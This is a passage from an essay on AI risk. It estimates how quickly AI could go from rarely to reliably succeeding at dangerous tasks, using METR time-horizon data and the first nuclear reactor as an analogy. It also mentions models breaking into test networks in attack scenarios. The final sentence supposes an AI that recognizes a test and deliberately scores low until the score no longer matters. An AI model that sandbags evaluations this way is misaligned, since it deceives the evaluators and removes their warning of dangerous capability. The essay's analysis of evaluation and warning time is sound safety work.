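Collier, another critic of the book, argues that "we'll have more than one shot at the goal" if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*). How much those extra attempts help depends on the time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its reliable use.

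The curves fitted to METR's data allow a rough estimate of how quickly AI could go from rarely succeeding at a dangerous task to usually succeeding. If evaluators give each new model ten attempts at the task, they have only an even chance of seeing at least one success when the true success rate is about 7%. Rising from 7% to 90% takes between 2.5 and 8 doublings of the time horizon, depending on how steep the curve for a single task is. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the rise would take between 11 months and almost three years. If automated research made progress three to five times as fast, as MacAskill expects, it would take between two and eleven months. Governments rarely pass a law that quickly, let alone agree on a treaty.

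Evaluators can get more warning by testing the parts of a task as well as the whole. Earlier results on the AI Security Institute's hardest network did not indicate that GPT-6 Astra would break into it, although the previous model had already succeeded in about a quarter of Irregular's full attack scenarios.

Good warning of a sudden change requires something to measure and a theory that relates the measurement to the threshold, as the first nuclear reactor shows. As Enrico Fermi's team added layers of uranium and graphite in 1942, they measured the neutrons and could predict at which layer the reaction would sustain itself. They crossed a sharp threshold safely because the neutron count, which is proportional to 1/(1 − k), rises steeply as k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, approaches 1, and because they had a theory that predicted this rise. For AI, the closest equivalent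 would be a measure of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which METR tried to estimate at Anthropic with very wide uncertainty. Such a measure could also fail in a way that Fermi's could not, because an AI that could recognize a test and had a reason to do badly would keep its score low until the score no longer mattered.
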